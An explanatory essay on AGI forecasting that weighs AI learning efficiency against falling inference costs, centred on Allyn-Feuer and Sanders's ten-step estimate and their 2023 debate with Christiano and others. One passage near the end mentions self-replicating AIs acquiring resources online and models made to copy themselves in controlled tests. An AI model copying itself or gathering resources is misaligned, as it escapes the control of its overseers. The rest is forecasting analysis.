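# Do current learning efficiency and falling inference costs imply near-term AGI?

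## Milestones, quantities and terms in the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. In 2023, two researchers estimated a less than 1% chance that a demanding version of AGI would arrive by 2043. In November 2026, a forecasting group wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

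Much of the argument starts from two facts that both camps accept. Today's AI models train on far more text than any person encounters, by some counts up to a million times more words than a child takes in while growing up. The price of running a model of a given ability also falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. People who hear only about the data tend to conclude that AGI is far off, reasoning that a machine that needs so much text to learn what a child picks up at home must lack something basic. Those who know only about the falling prices tend to think AGI is near, because they expect AI to soon do cheaply whatever it now does at great expense.

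Neither conclusion follows yet. Learning efficiency concerns how a model learns from data, while inference costs are what it costs to use the model afterwards. The two people may also mean different things by "AGI".

### How a language model learns and works

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands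 of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text instead of answering it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

Further training makes the base model useful, partly by teaching it to imitate good answers. The part that matters most here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training shifts its weights towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches or code passes its tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with program-checked scores, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). RL needs no new human text, but it does need many attempts and tasks that can be scored.

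Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, whatever the user types. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before answering, which uses more computing.

A model can still pick up a task during inference from instructions or examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Türkoğlu gives an early measurement from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with no worked examples in the prompt and 71.2% with them. The researchers who ran the test could not tell whether the examples had taught GPT-3 anything new or had only helped it recognise a kind of task from its pretraining. The distinction matters because a model that can learn something new from a few examples may be a quick learner in use, even though its training was slow and wasteful.

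### Data, training computation and cost of use

People in this debate often conflate three quantities: sample efficiency, training computation and inference cost. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and the learning gap is the difference in sample efficiency between people and current AI models. Training computation is the total arithmetic that training takes. Inference cost is the cost of running the trained model.

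A comparison of two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, shows that the amount of training data and the cost of use can change while training computation stays the same. Türkoğlu recounts that both models used the same training computation, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on more text. (Training computation grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can train on about four times as much text for the same total.) Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad knowledge test against Gopher's 60.0%, and its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

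A falling price for using AI does not by itself show that models have begun to learn more like people do. A developer can sometimes make a model cheaper to run by training it on more data. Even a model that learned very inefficiently need not be expensive to run, since its developer pays for the training once and can then run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Inference cost can mean the cost per token, per task or per hour of equivalent human work. In a test that Türkoğlu cites, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per competition problem and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without that kind of reasoning, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. At the same price per token, each attempt by R1 would cost about twelve times as much. Whether the extra accuracy justifies that cost depends on the value of a solved problem, which the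 price per token doesn't measure.

### Four milestones

The term "AGI" is too loose to forecast with. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Early in 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence disputed a commentator's view that Claude Opus 4.5, a model then on sale, already met that definition, and gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of what it could not do. Survey answers also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task. The median was 2116 for a milestone that sounds nearly identical, every human occupation becoming fully automatable.

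Most of the argument concerns four narrower milestones. One is transformative AGI, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) define in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* using the rules of a forecasting contest. It must do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at roughly human cost or less, and it must already be in use at scale by the date in question. They set human cost at $25 an hour, which has to cover the AI's inference, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They meant this figure to be generous, since it was above what 90% of the world's workers earned.

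The other three milestones come from the AI Futures Project. An automated coder can replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of AI research, and it judges which experiments to run as well as the best human researcher does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather rely on SARs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The broadest of the three, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. For modelling, the AI Futures Project treats this as the ability to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.

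| Milestone | Work the AI must be able to do | Physical work | Limit on cost | Wide use required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AGI | Nearly all valuable human work | Yes | $25 an hour, robots and training included | Yes |
| Automated coder | All coding at an AI company | No | 5% of the company's computing | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, coding included | No | 1% of the company's computing for research, 5% for coding | No |
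| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive work | No | Half of US AI computing for any tenth of the remote jobs | No |

The differences are large enough that two seemingly opposed forecasts can both come true. Suppose a company builds a SAR in 2027 and a TED-AI a year later, but in 2043 a robot that can clean a house still costs $60 an hour to run. The November 2026 forecast would have been right, but transformative AGI would not have arrived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw such cases, and their list of advances that would not meet their bar includes an AGI that is as intelligent as a person and writes best-selling books and well-cited papers, but takes outsized computing to train and run.

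The forecasts also treat delay differently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lower their estimate to account for the chance that regulation, war, a pandemic or an economic depression interferes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates than these two updates give, even if they accept the updates' views on the technology.

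Still, forecasts may be in tension even if they do not contradict each other. An AI that outperforms the best human researchers could presumably help design chips and robots too, so anyone who expects such an AI in 2027 has a reason to raise the odds of transformative AGI by 2043.

People use "timeline" for the wait until a particular capability, until some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Here it means a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. A single year taken from that distribution can mislead. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, a gap of about two years. But the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were about 40 years apart, April 2030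 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

### Conditional probability, the chain rule and independence

A forecast that depends on several things all happening needs a rule for combining their probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A happens. The chance that both happen is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

With more than two events, we also multiply by the probability of the third given the first two, then by that of the fourth given the first three, and so on. This is the chain rule, and it always holds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use it to estimate the probability of transformative AGI. They list events that are each necessary for it and together sufficient, then multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened.

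Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so P(B | A) = P(B). Multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the probability that both happen only when they are independent.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an automated coder arrives within two years (A), and a 50% chance that TED-AI follows the automated coder in less than a year, whenever the coder arrives (B). If A and B are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

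But the two events are probably not independent, for a reason Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Much of the uncertainty about both stages comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of computing and research yields. If the automated coder arrives early, that is evidence of a high yield, which would make the next stage quick as well. Suppose P(B | A), the chance of a quick next stage given an early automated coder, is 70%. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, up from 25%. The chance that neither happens also rises from 25% to 35%, so the link makes both the fastest and slowest outcomes more likely and is not a general reason to expect fast progress.

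Even a ten-point correction has a large effect when it compounds over ten steps. Multiplying ten probabilities of 50% gives about 0.1%, whereas multiplying one of 50% by nine of 70% gives about 2%, twenty times as much.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI models now write software, work for many hours without help and contribute to research mathematics. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, traces the change through Claude, Anthropic's model family. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photograph or search the internet. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace messaging app. A year later, AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that by October 2026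 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because of AI's contribution to the research. Naam, however, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work there than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI finishes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predict.

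## The ten-step estimate that put human-cost AGI below 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote their forecast in June 2023 for the AI Worldviews Contest, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran to find arguments that might change its views on AI. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics, and Sanders, a physicist by training, works at OpenAI. They doubted transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 because so much would have to happen in twenty years, not because they expected AI to stall. They put its chance by 2100 at 41%. Sanders later guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought", and agreed that AGI of some kind was much more likely by 2043 than the cheap, universal kind the contest asked about.

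Their chain of conditional probabilities has ten steps. The last column below multiplies the probabilities down to that row.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Inference for an hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
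| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

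The top five rows multiply to about a 1.1% chance of success if nothing interrupts progress. The 60% for algorithms leaves a 40% chance that in 2043 no algorithm can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Sanders defended that number by arguing that easier problems were taking more than twenty years and that AI scientists had a record of overconfidence. He also thought existing robot bodies were too poor for most human jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. His evidence was that companies hardly use remotely operated robots, although plenty of intelligent people around the world would operate one for a dollar an hour.

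The bottom five rows cover only disruptions that would delay transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world otherwise on course, but only a 30% chance that war would cause a long enough delay. They put the chance of a depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over the period, and assumed that half of such depressions would cause AGI to miss the deadline. The row on AI-caused delay includes the possibility that an expensive superintelligent system warns people to slow down.

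These discounts are large because they assume an arrival close to the deadline. If transformative AGI is barely achievable by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last few years before then, when any delay could push it past 2043. For example, Sanders expected the loss of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to set the industry back by a few years while other factories retooled. He thought this might have an even chance of delaying AGI past 2043 if it would otherwise have arrived in the final five or ten years. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 has more than a decade to absorb delays and should discount much less.

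The two lowest probabilities in the table, 40% for fast learning and 16% for cheap inference, are also the most relevant to the dispute over learning and prices. Treating fast learning as certain would raise the final product from 0.4% to 1.0%, and treating cheap inference as certain would raise it to 2.5%. Treating both as certain would still give only 6.2%, provided that the other eight probabilities are right and that multiplying them is legitimate.

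### Learning faster than humans

People learn a job largely in sequence, by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. Many jobs take years to learn this way. Sanders gave the example of an AGI developed in 2038, which would leave about four years to train it for nearly every kind of human work. An AGI that learned only at the human pace would not learn many jobs in time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that transformative AGI by 2043 depends on non-sequential RL methods, for which human learning offers no real precedent.

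AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite its 44 million games in 9 hours, or nearly 1,400 games a second. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play as many.

Sanders named two conditions that make this speed possible. A computer can represent the state of the game exactly with little computation, and it can work out who has won just as easily. Driving meets neither condition. Simulated streets differ from real ones, so companies send out fleets to cover millions of miles. Learning from real collisions is very expensive, so the companies also pay test drivers and people who label recordings. More chips cannot remove this expense, because the scarce input is feedback from the world.

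Several critics answered that AI already learns faster than people, since a language model trains in weeks or months while a child needs years to acquire language. Sanders replied that the slow part is the cycle around the training run, in which a company deploys a system, gathers data, trains on it and deploys again with a new plan for collecting more. One critic thought the comparison with teenage drivers unfair, because a teenager has spent well over a decade learning to recognise objects before the first driving lesson.

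The argument becomes clearer as a piece of arithmetic. The time needed to learn a skill is roughly

number of successive rounds × length of one round,

where a round means acting, getting the result and adjusting. Running more copies of the AI yields more experience in each round, so fewer rounds may be enough. It does nothing to the length of a round. A thousand AI managers placed in a thousand companies can pool what they have learned after a year, but the year has to pass first.

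Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the number of rounds would be manageable. Developers can easily run tens of thousands of copies at once, and Christiano judged that 10,000 copies would cut the serial learning time at least tenfold, which was all the forecast needed. He extrapolated from existing RL to guess that a hard skill might take about 10,000 rounds, or a little over a year at an hour per round. He found it hard to think of physical tasks that give no useful feedback within an hour.

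His figures depend heavily on the assumption of an hour between rounds. With a day between rounds, 10,000 rounds take 27 years. For jobs with slow feedback, the AI would therefore need to learn in far fewer rounds. People do this by transferring what they already know. Someone who can already walk and judge distances learns to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours. Christiano expected AI to have at least as much to transfer from, including simulated environments, predictions of what experts would do, and shorter physical tasks.

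He also made an argument that didn't rely on parallel copies. People become capable researchers after about 20 years of experience. An AI with human-like learning that ran at ten times human speed could gain the same experience in two years, and could then help automate the rest.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but disagreed about how much human work depends on slow contact with the real world. Companies very rarely hire a chief executive with under two years' experience, however clever and well read, which he took as a sign that some of the job has to be learned by dealing with customers, suppliers and staff. He also struggled to picture an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor through massively parallel trial and error on children. But he allowed that it might first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and transfer those skills to teaching swimming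 "without any children ever drowning". He said he was open to a number higher than 40%. When accused of overlooking very sample-efficient AI, he answered that he had considered it but did not think it was certain.

The serial-feedback argument is strongest for transformative AGI, the milestone used in the estimate. That milestone requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, so it can't be reached until AI has learned the jobs that take longest to learn. Much of AI research, by contrast, consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, where results often come back within hours or days. Slow progress in teaching AI to run a company or a swimming class is therefore weak evidence against a superhuman AI researcher. Christiano thought that AI was much worse than people at learning quickly and would probably transform the economy long before it caught up.

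### Running AGI for $25 an hour

To estimate what AGI would cost to run, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders first estimated that the human brain's useful work is equivalent to 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second. The figure draws on attempts to imitate a single biological neuron with an artificial network, which had to be surprisingly large. In his exchange with Christiano, Sanders said this implied around a million operations per second for each synapse, a connection between two neurons. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a common estimate for the whole brain, gives the range they used.

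They used the brain figure as the middle of a very wide distribution, which stretched about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) either way. An AGI in 2043 might need as little as 10¹⁶ operations per second or as much as 10²⁵. They did not claim that an AGI would have to simulate a brain.

They estimated that $25 an hour in 2023 bought about 100,000 times less computing power than the brain figure. A rough check gives a similar answer. One critic in the same debate quoted a rental price of $0.87 an hour for an A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time. At that price, $25 an hour would rent about 29 A100s, with a combined peak of about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times less than the brain figure.

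They expected hardware to become about 100 times more cost-effective by 2043, doubling every three years. That closes two of the five orders of magnitude and leaves a factor of 1,000. An AGI that needed as much computing as they attributed to the brain would then cost around $25,000 an hour. It would cost under $25 only if it needed about a thousandth of that computing or if chips improved much more than they expected.

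The 16% comes from combining these two uncertainties. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assigned probabilities to different computing requirements and to different hardware gains, multiplied them for every pairing, and added up the pairings that came in below $25. A simplified version shows the mechanism. They gave about a 20% chance that AGI would need no more than a thousandth of the brain figure. Suppose the chance is 10% for a ten-thousandth and 30% for a hundredth. Suppose too, with weights invented for the example, that hardware improves 10-fold with 45% probability, 100-fold with 50% and 1,000-fold with 5%. A smaller hardware gain requires a more frugal AGI, so the chance of success is

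0.45 × 10% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 16%.

The result depends on where the distribution is centred. If the brain figure is ten times too high, each of the three probabilities in the example increases by about ten percentage points, and the result rises from 16% to 26%.

Christiano was more sceptical of this step than of any other. He doubted that a synapse does useful work equivalent to a million operations. The neuron studies measured how hard it is to reproduce a cell's behaviour in detail, and much of that detail may exist because the cell has to stay alive, grow and save energy. Before looking at how AI had performed, he would have given even odds on the question, but he thought the performance was strong evidence against the high figure. If the visual cortex did that much computing, matching it should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used. Yet AI already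 equalled people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Boston Dynamics, a robotics company, got better movement than small animals manage, using controllers that ran on roughly one operation per synapse.

In reply, Sanders stressed the width of the distribution and said that he expected early AGIs to be very inefficient by later standards. He also conceded that he could be persuaded to lower the brain figure by one or two orders of magnitude. First, neurons can fire up to about 100 times a second, but they probably carry less information than that rate suggests, which alone might justify lowering the figure by one order. Second, a smaller artificial network that nobody has found yet might imitate a neuron equally well. Third, although it may take many artificial units to imitate a synapse, it may also take many synapses to imitate one artificial unit.

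He calculated that the change would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of this step. That would raise the probability of cheap inference to between 26% and 36% and the final product to between 0.65% and 0.9%, still under the 1% in the paper's title. Larger corrections are defensible, though. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy centred on about 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than five orders of magnitude below the paper's figure. If each order of magnitude adds about ten percentage points, the step rises to roughly 70% and the product to a little under 2%.

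The progress of language models since 2023 supports the critics on this point. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token it writes, so one that used a trillion weights for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about two millionths of the bottom of the brain range. Even a thousand copies working together would stay well below that range. Models of broadly this type now work unaided for many hours and contribute to research mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with cognitive work requiring anywhere near 10²⁰ operations per second. The evidence is thinner for physical jobs, which the $25 also has to cover. This comparison with the brain does not measure what customers pay or how fast the price falls.

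### Self-driving as a test case

Driving was the main example on both sides. It draws on perception, prediction, planning and control. Companies have spent billions on it, and any adult can judge the result.

Christiano argued that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were using the slow progress of driverless cars inconsistently. By their numbers, there was only about a 12% chance that 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough for AI to match a brain in 2043 (60% for the algorithms times 20% for needing a thousandth of the computing). If driving takes a tenth of a brain, even that optimistic case would require 10¹⁶ operations per second for a car, and existing cars had about 10¹⁴. On this view, nobody should have expected the cars to work, whatever data they trained on, so their failure by 2023 was no further evidence that learning from the real world is slow. Bad algorithms, slow feedback and too little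 computing would each have explained the failure alone, but the estimate counted them as three separate obstacles.

Sanders replied that this was an "excellent argument" and that perhaps they should update on it, though he felt resistant. He then tried the paper's method on driving. If driving takes 1% of a brain, the central estimate is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the usual four orders of magnitude either way give a range from 10¹⁴ to 10²³. The true figure was at the bottom of that range, after more than a decade of work, and the cars still drove worse than people in several respects. He thought the method had done reasonably well, but admitted that his reasoning was motivated.

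It is a weak defence, because a range spanning nine orders of magnitude will contain almost any outcome, and the cost depends on where in the range the outcome falls. If AGI also fell at the bottom of its range, it would need about 10¹⁶ operations per second, close to what $25 an hour could rent in 2023. The expected hundredfold improvement in hardware would then be far more than needed.

Sanders replied more convincingly that the human brain's advantage lies in generalising from few examples. If a person and an AI train on one route until the AI drives it better, and both then try a different road, the person will do far better. A car that works in one carefully mapped city has solved a narrower problem, and the general one might take a hundred times more computing. He also pointed to the trade-off between training and running costs. A driver that needed only 10¹² operations per second might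 be possible after a trillion simulated miles, but it would be little evidence about AGI if nobody could afford equivalent training for every other job. The learning gap and inference cost are therefore more closely linked than the ten-step table suggests.

Both men had made earlier forecasts about self-driving cars. In 2017 Christiano's median forecast was that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The true number was zero or one, depending on the definition. About five years before the debate, Sanders had predicted with 90% confidence that self-driving cars would not be on sale by 2025, and with equal confidence that they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them. He had also expected the taxis to spread slowly, city by city, starting in the United States. In 2023 he judged that these predictions were holding up,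 and robotaxis have largely kept to that pattern since. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, opened its service to everyone in Phoenix in 2020 but in San Francisco and Los Angeles only in 2024. By the end of 2025 it also offered rides in Austin and Atlanta, and it has added more cities in 2026. Chinese companies run their own services in China and the Gulf.

He also set out how the state of robotaxis in 2030 should change his mind about AGI. Wide use across the United States, with few robotaxis elsewhere and few privately owned self-driving cars, would match his expectations and leave his view unchanged. Continued trouble with crowded car parks and unusual situations would make him more pessimistic. He would see strong reason for optimism if cars quickly learned to drive in places with new signs and rules, which would show up as a rapid spread across countries. As of late 2026, the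 record is closest to the outcome he expected, though the time between launches in new cities has shortened. That may reflect better generalisation or just more money and vehicles, and the number of cities doesn't show which.

### Sanders's predictions for 2030

In the same debate, Sanders listed nine things he predicted AI would not be doing by 2030. The list is useful because it turns the step on learning into predictions anyone can check. They can't be confirmed until 2030, more than three years from now, but any of them could already have been proved wrong.

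Several of Sanders's predictions involve tasks that require a body or long practice in physical surroundings. He predicted that no AI driver would be able to work in every country, which still holds because robotaxis operate only in a limited number of prepared areas. He also predicted no AI swimming instructors, and there are none. There is also no AI that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it away, a test that rules out cars built or refitted for self-driving.

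Sanders's prediction that AI would not clean his home is harder to score because he listed laundry, dishwashing, vacuuming "and/or" wiping. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for two decades when he wrote, so read literally, the prediction was already wrong. He presumably meant a machine that takes over the housework. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, but it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. That falls short of what Sanders had in mind, though it weakens his observation that hardly anyone uses remotely operated robots.

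AI retail workers are a mixed case. Software can answer customers, set prices and order stock, while people still fill the shelves and handle problems in the shop. The prediction holds if "AI retail worker" means a replacement for a shop assistant.

The remaining four are mainly cognitive and look less secure. AI agents now divide up work and assign it to other agents, which is part of a manager's job, but AI has not taken over managing human staff on any scale. The prediction that no AI chief executives would run their own companies also holds for now, but many countries legally require human directors, so capability alone will not decide it. Sanders also predicted that no self-replicating AIs would roam the internet and acquire resources. Researchers have got models to copy themselves in controlled tests, but that is a long way from a self-sustaining population, and the prediction appears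 to hold.

The remaining item is an AI that can do all of Sanders's 2023 job at OpenAI. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI already does a growing part of such work, but it does not yet do all of it. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, the prediction about Sanders's job will almost certainly fail by 2030. Most of the list could still hold, because an AI can do research without being able to do manual work or drive.

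## The case that AI need not learn efficiently to arrive soon

Every copy of a trained language model starts with all the skill of the original, whereas a person who spends ten years learning a trade can then work in only one place at a time. So training can be very wasteful by human standards and still produce cheap labour, provided the copies do enough work to pay for it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives one of the clearest accounts of this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, though he doubts that it is enough for AGI. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would reach retirement age having read only a small part of the code, and even a graduate could work on only one project at a time. An AI company can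 afford the equivalent because it trains with enormous amounts of computing power at once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel concludes that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a profit.

### Whether AI has to learn faster than people

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, objected in 2023 to the step in the ten-step estimate that requires AGIs to learn faster than humans. He thought AI had either already met this condition or did not need to. Like other critics, he compared language models with children acquiring language, and added that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, went from no knowledge of Go to superhuman play in three days. Both comparisons measure calendar time and leave out how much more experience the AI needed.

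His claim that fast learning is unnecessary is harder to answer. Sanders replied that the fast-learning step deserved a probability because nobody could be 100% sure that AGIs would be able to learn everything in parallel. That is a fair reply to someone who says that fast learning is certain, but a step belongs in a chain of multiplied probabilities only if the outcome requires it. If AI can become good at a job through slow and expensive learning, the step should be removed, however uncertain fast learning may be.

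Whether AI needs to learn quickly depends on the milestone. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy well before it learned as quickly as people. He preferred to look at its overall economic effect, and thought it a mistake to ask whether some job would remain that AI could not do. He argued that there will always be tasks that AI does well and people can't do at all, but that AIs would be wrong to conclude from this that human economies must grow slowly.

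Sanders partly agreed. The contest had fixed the definition of AGI, and he said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as a person, or for AI that more than doubled the world's output. Stein-Perlman thought doing nearly all valuable work was a much higher bar than the ability that worried him most, taking control away from people. The case for near-term AI despite inefficient learning is therefore strongest for milestones that AI could reach while still unable to do some jobs.

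### What training adds to the cost of an hour's work

The cost of an hour of AI work is roughly

running cost per hour + training cost ÷ total hours of use.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the last term can vary.

| What the developer pays for | Cost | Hours of use | Added cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | $5 billion | 10 billion | $0.50 |
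| Expert data for a common skill | $1 million | 10 million | $0.10 |
| Expert data for a rare skill | $1 million | 10,000 | $100 |

Ten billion hours is the work of five million full-time employees for a year, at 2,000 hours each. Spread over that many hours, even a $5 billion training run adds only $0.50 an hour to the cost. The rare skill amounts to only five employees' work for a year, or 10,000 hours. The expert data for it costs much less in total than the training run, but it adds $100 to the cost of each hour. That is four times the cost of a person paid $25 an hour, before the company pays anything to run the AI.

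Poor learning efficiency still adds to costs in the favourable cases. If the general model had needed ten times as much training, at $50 billion, training would add $5 to the cost of each hour of use, which a buyer might accept. If it had needed a hundred times as much, training would add $50 an hour, and the AI would be too expensive for most jobs unless people used it for many more hours.

The industry that supplies expert data like that in the table already earns billions of dollars a year. Patel reports that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He mentions one job listing for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files.

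Suppose an AI costs $5 an hour to run and replaces work that costs $25. Each hour saves $20, so a developer that has spent $1 million on expert data recovers it after 50,000 hours, or 25 years of one person's full-time work. Workers worldwide put in that many hours of bookkeeping, routine programming or customer service very quickly. Patel agrees that developers can train models quite easily on these common white-collar tasks. He takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that such tasks are worth a great deal even if AI never learns as efficiently as people do.

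The argument fails for knowledge that only one workplace can use. An office manager may need to know which customers always pay late, which supplier will rush an order and why the accounts from two years ago don't add up. A new employee learns this in the first few months. If the AI saves $20 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, the employer can spend at most $40,000 a year on teaching it. That is too little to hire hundreds of experts, and outside experts would not know these details. Some of the information could go into the prompt, so the size of the problem depends partly on how much a model can learn in use without retraining.

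Many jobs require both kinds of knowledge. An AI that has mastered general accountancy may do most of an accountant's tasks very cheaply and still be unable to replace the accountant. This would have large economic effects but fall short of transformative AGI.

Teaching AI a rare skill can still be worth the expense if the work is valuable enough. An extra $100 an hour would be prohibitive for a clerk's work but barely noticeable for work worth $5,000 an hour. Although few people work in AI research, the expense is easier to justify there because companies pay leading researchers very highly, and any improvement an AI researcher finds can go into every later model.

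One defender of short timelines even suggests that people would also learn in this laborious way if they could. On hard tasks, people would often gain from building their own training material, but each person can use the resulting skill only once, so they invest too little in it. AI can learn a skill once and use it everywhere. On this view, part of the learning gap reflects a sensible choice by developers, who have less reason than a human student to economise on practice. That is plausible for common skills, but it does not explain why the model needs so much practice.

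### An AGI on 32 chips

One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that two of the ten steps had already happened by 2023. For fast learning, the commenter also relied on calendar time, citing the month or so Meta took to train its language model LLaMA. For the cost of inference, the commenter supposed that a transformative AGI might run on 32 A100 chips, which would cost $27.84 an hour at $0.87 per chip. The commenter put the probability of this step at 1.

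The sum doesn't support that conclusion, since $27.84 is more than $25. This is a minor problem, because a price cut of just over 10% would bring the cost below $25. The bigger problem is that the commenter gave no reason for assuming 32 chips. If the AGI needed 320, it would cost $278.40 an hour, and nothing in the calculation shows which number is right.

The estimate also assumes the point in dispute, that 32 A100s would be enough for AGI. They would be enough only for an AGI at the very bottom of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered, and Sanders replied that nobody knew whether 32 chips would be enough. The estimate also leaves out robots and training costs.

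Stein-Perlman's narrower claim holds up better. He observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already wrote text for much less than a person paid $25 an hour would cost to write something similar. The claim covered one kind of work and did not require guessing what a complete AGI would need.

### Computing as a substitute for better algorithms

Spreading the cost of training helps only if the training works, so the case also depends on the claim that enough computing can make up for poor learning methods. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay by an opponent, treats this claim as central to the argument for near-term AGI. According to that argument, if AI needs 2,500 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, developers will simply supply it.

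In the 2023 debate, Stein-Perlman argued that computing and algorithms largely trade off against each other. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithms for AGI exist without saying how much computing is available to run them. Christiano guessed that the methods of 2013 could do almost anything AI did in 2023, given far more computing and some adjustment. He added that researchers rarely see how easy a problem would be with plenty of computing, so the failures of small systems are poor evidence that the algorithms are missing. He objected to the 60% in the first row of the ten-step table for the same reason.

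Reinforcement learning lets developers substitute computing for training data written by people. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in only one of every 1,000 attempts, and a program can check the answers. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 63%, and after 5,000 it is over 99%. The developer can then train the model on the successful attempts, which makes success more likely the next time.

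This method works only if the model has some chance of success to begin with, as Patel notes, because no number of attempts will help if the chance is zero. It also requires an easy way to recognise success, which exists for AlphaZero's chess games and for proofs but not for a new company strategy.

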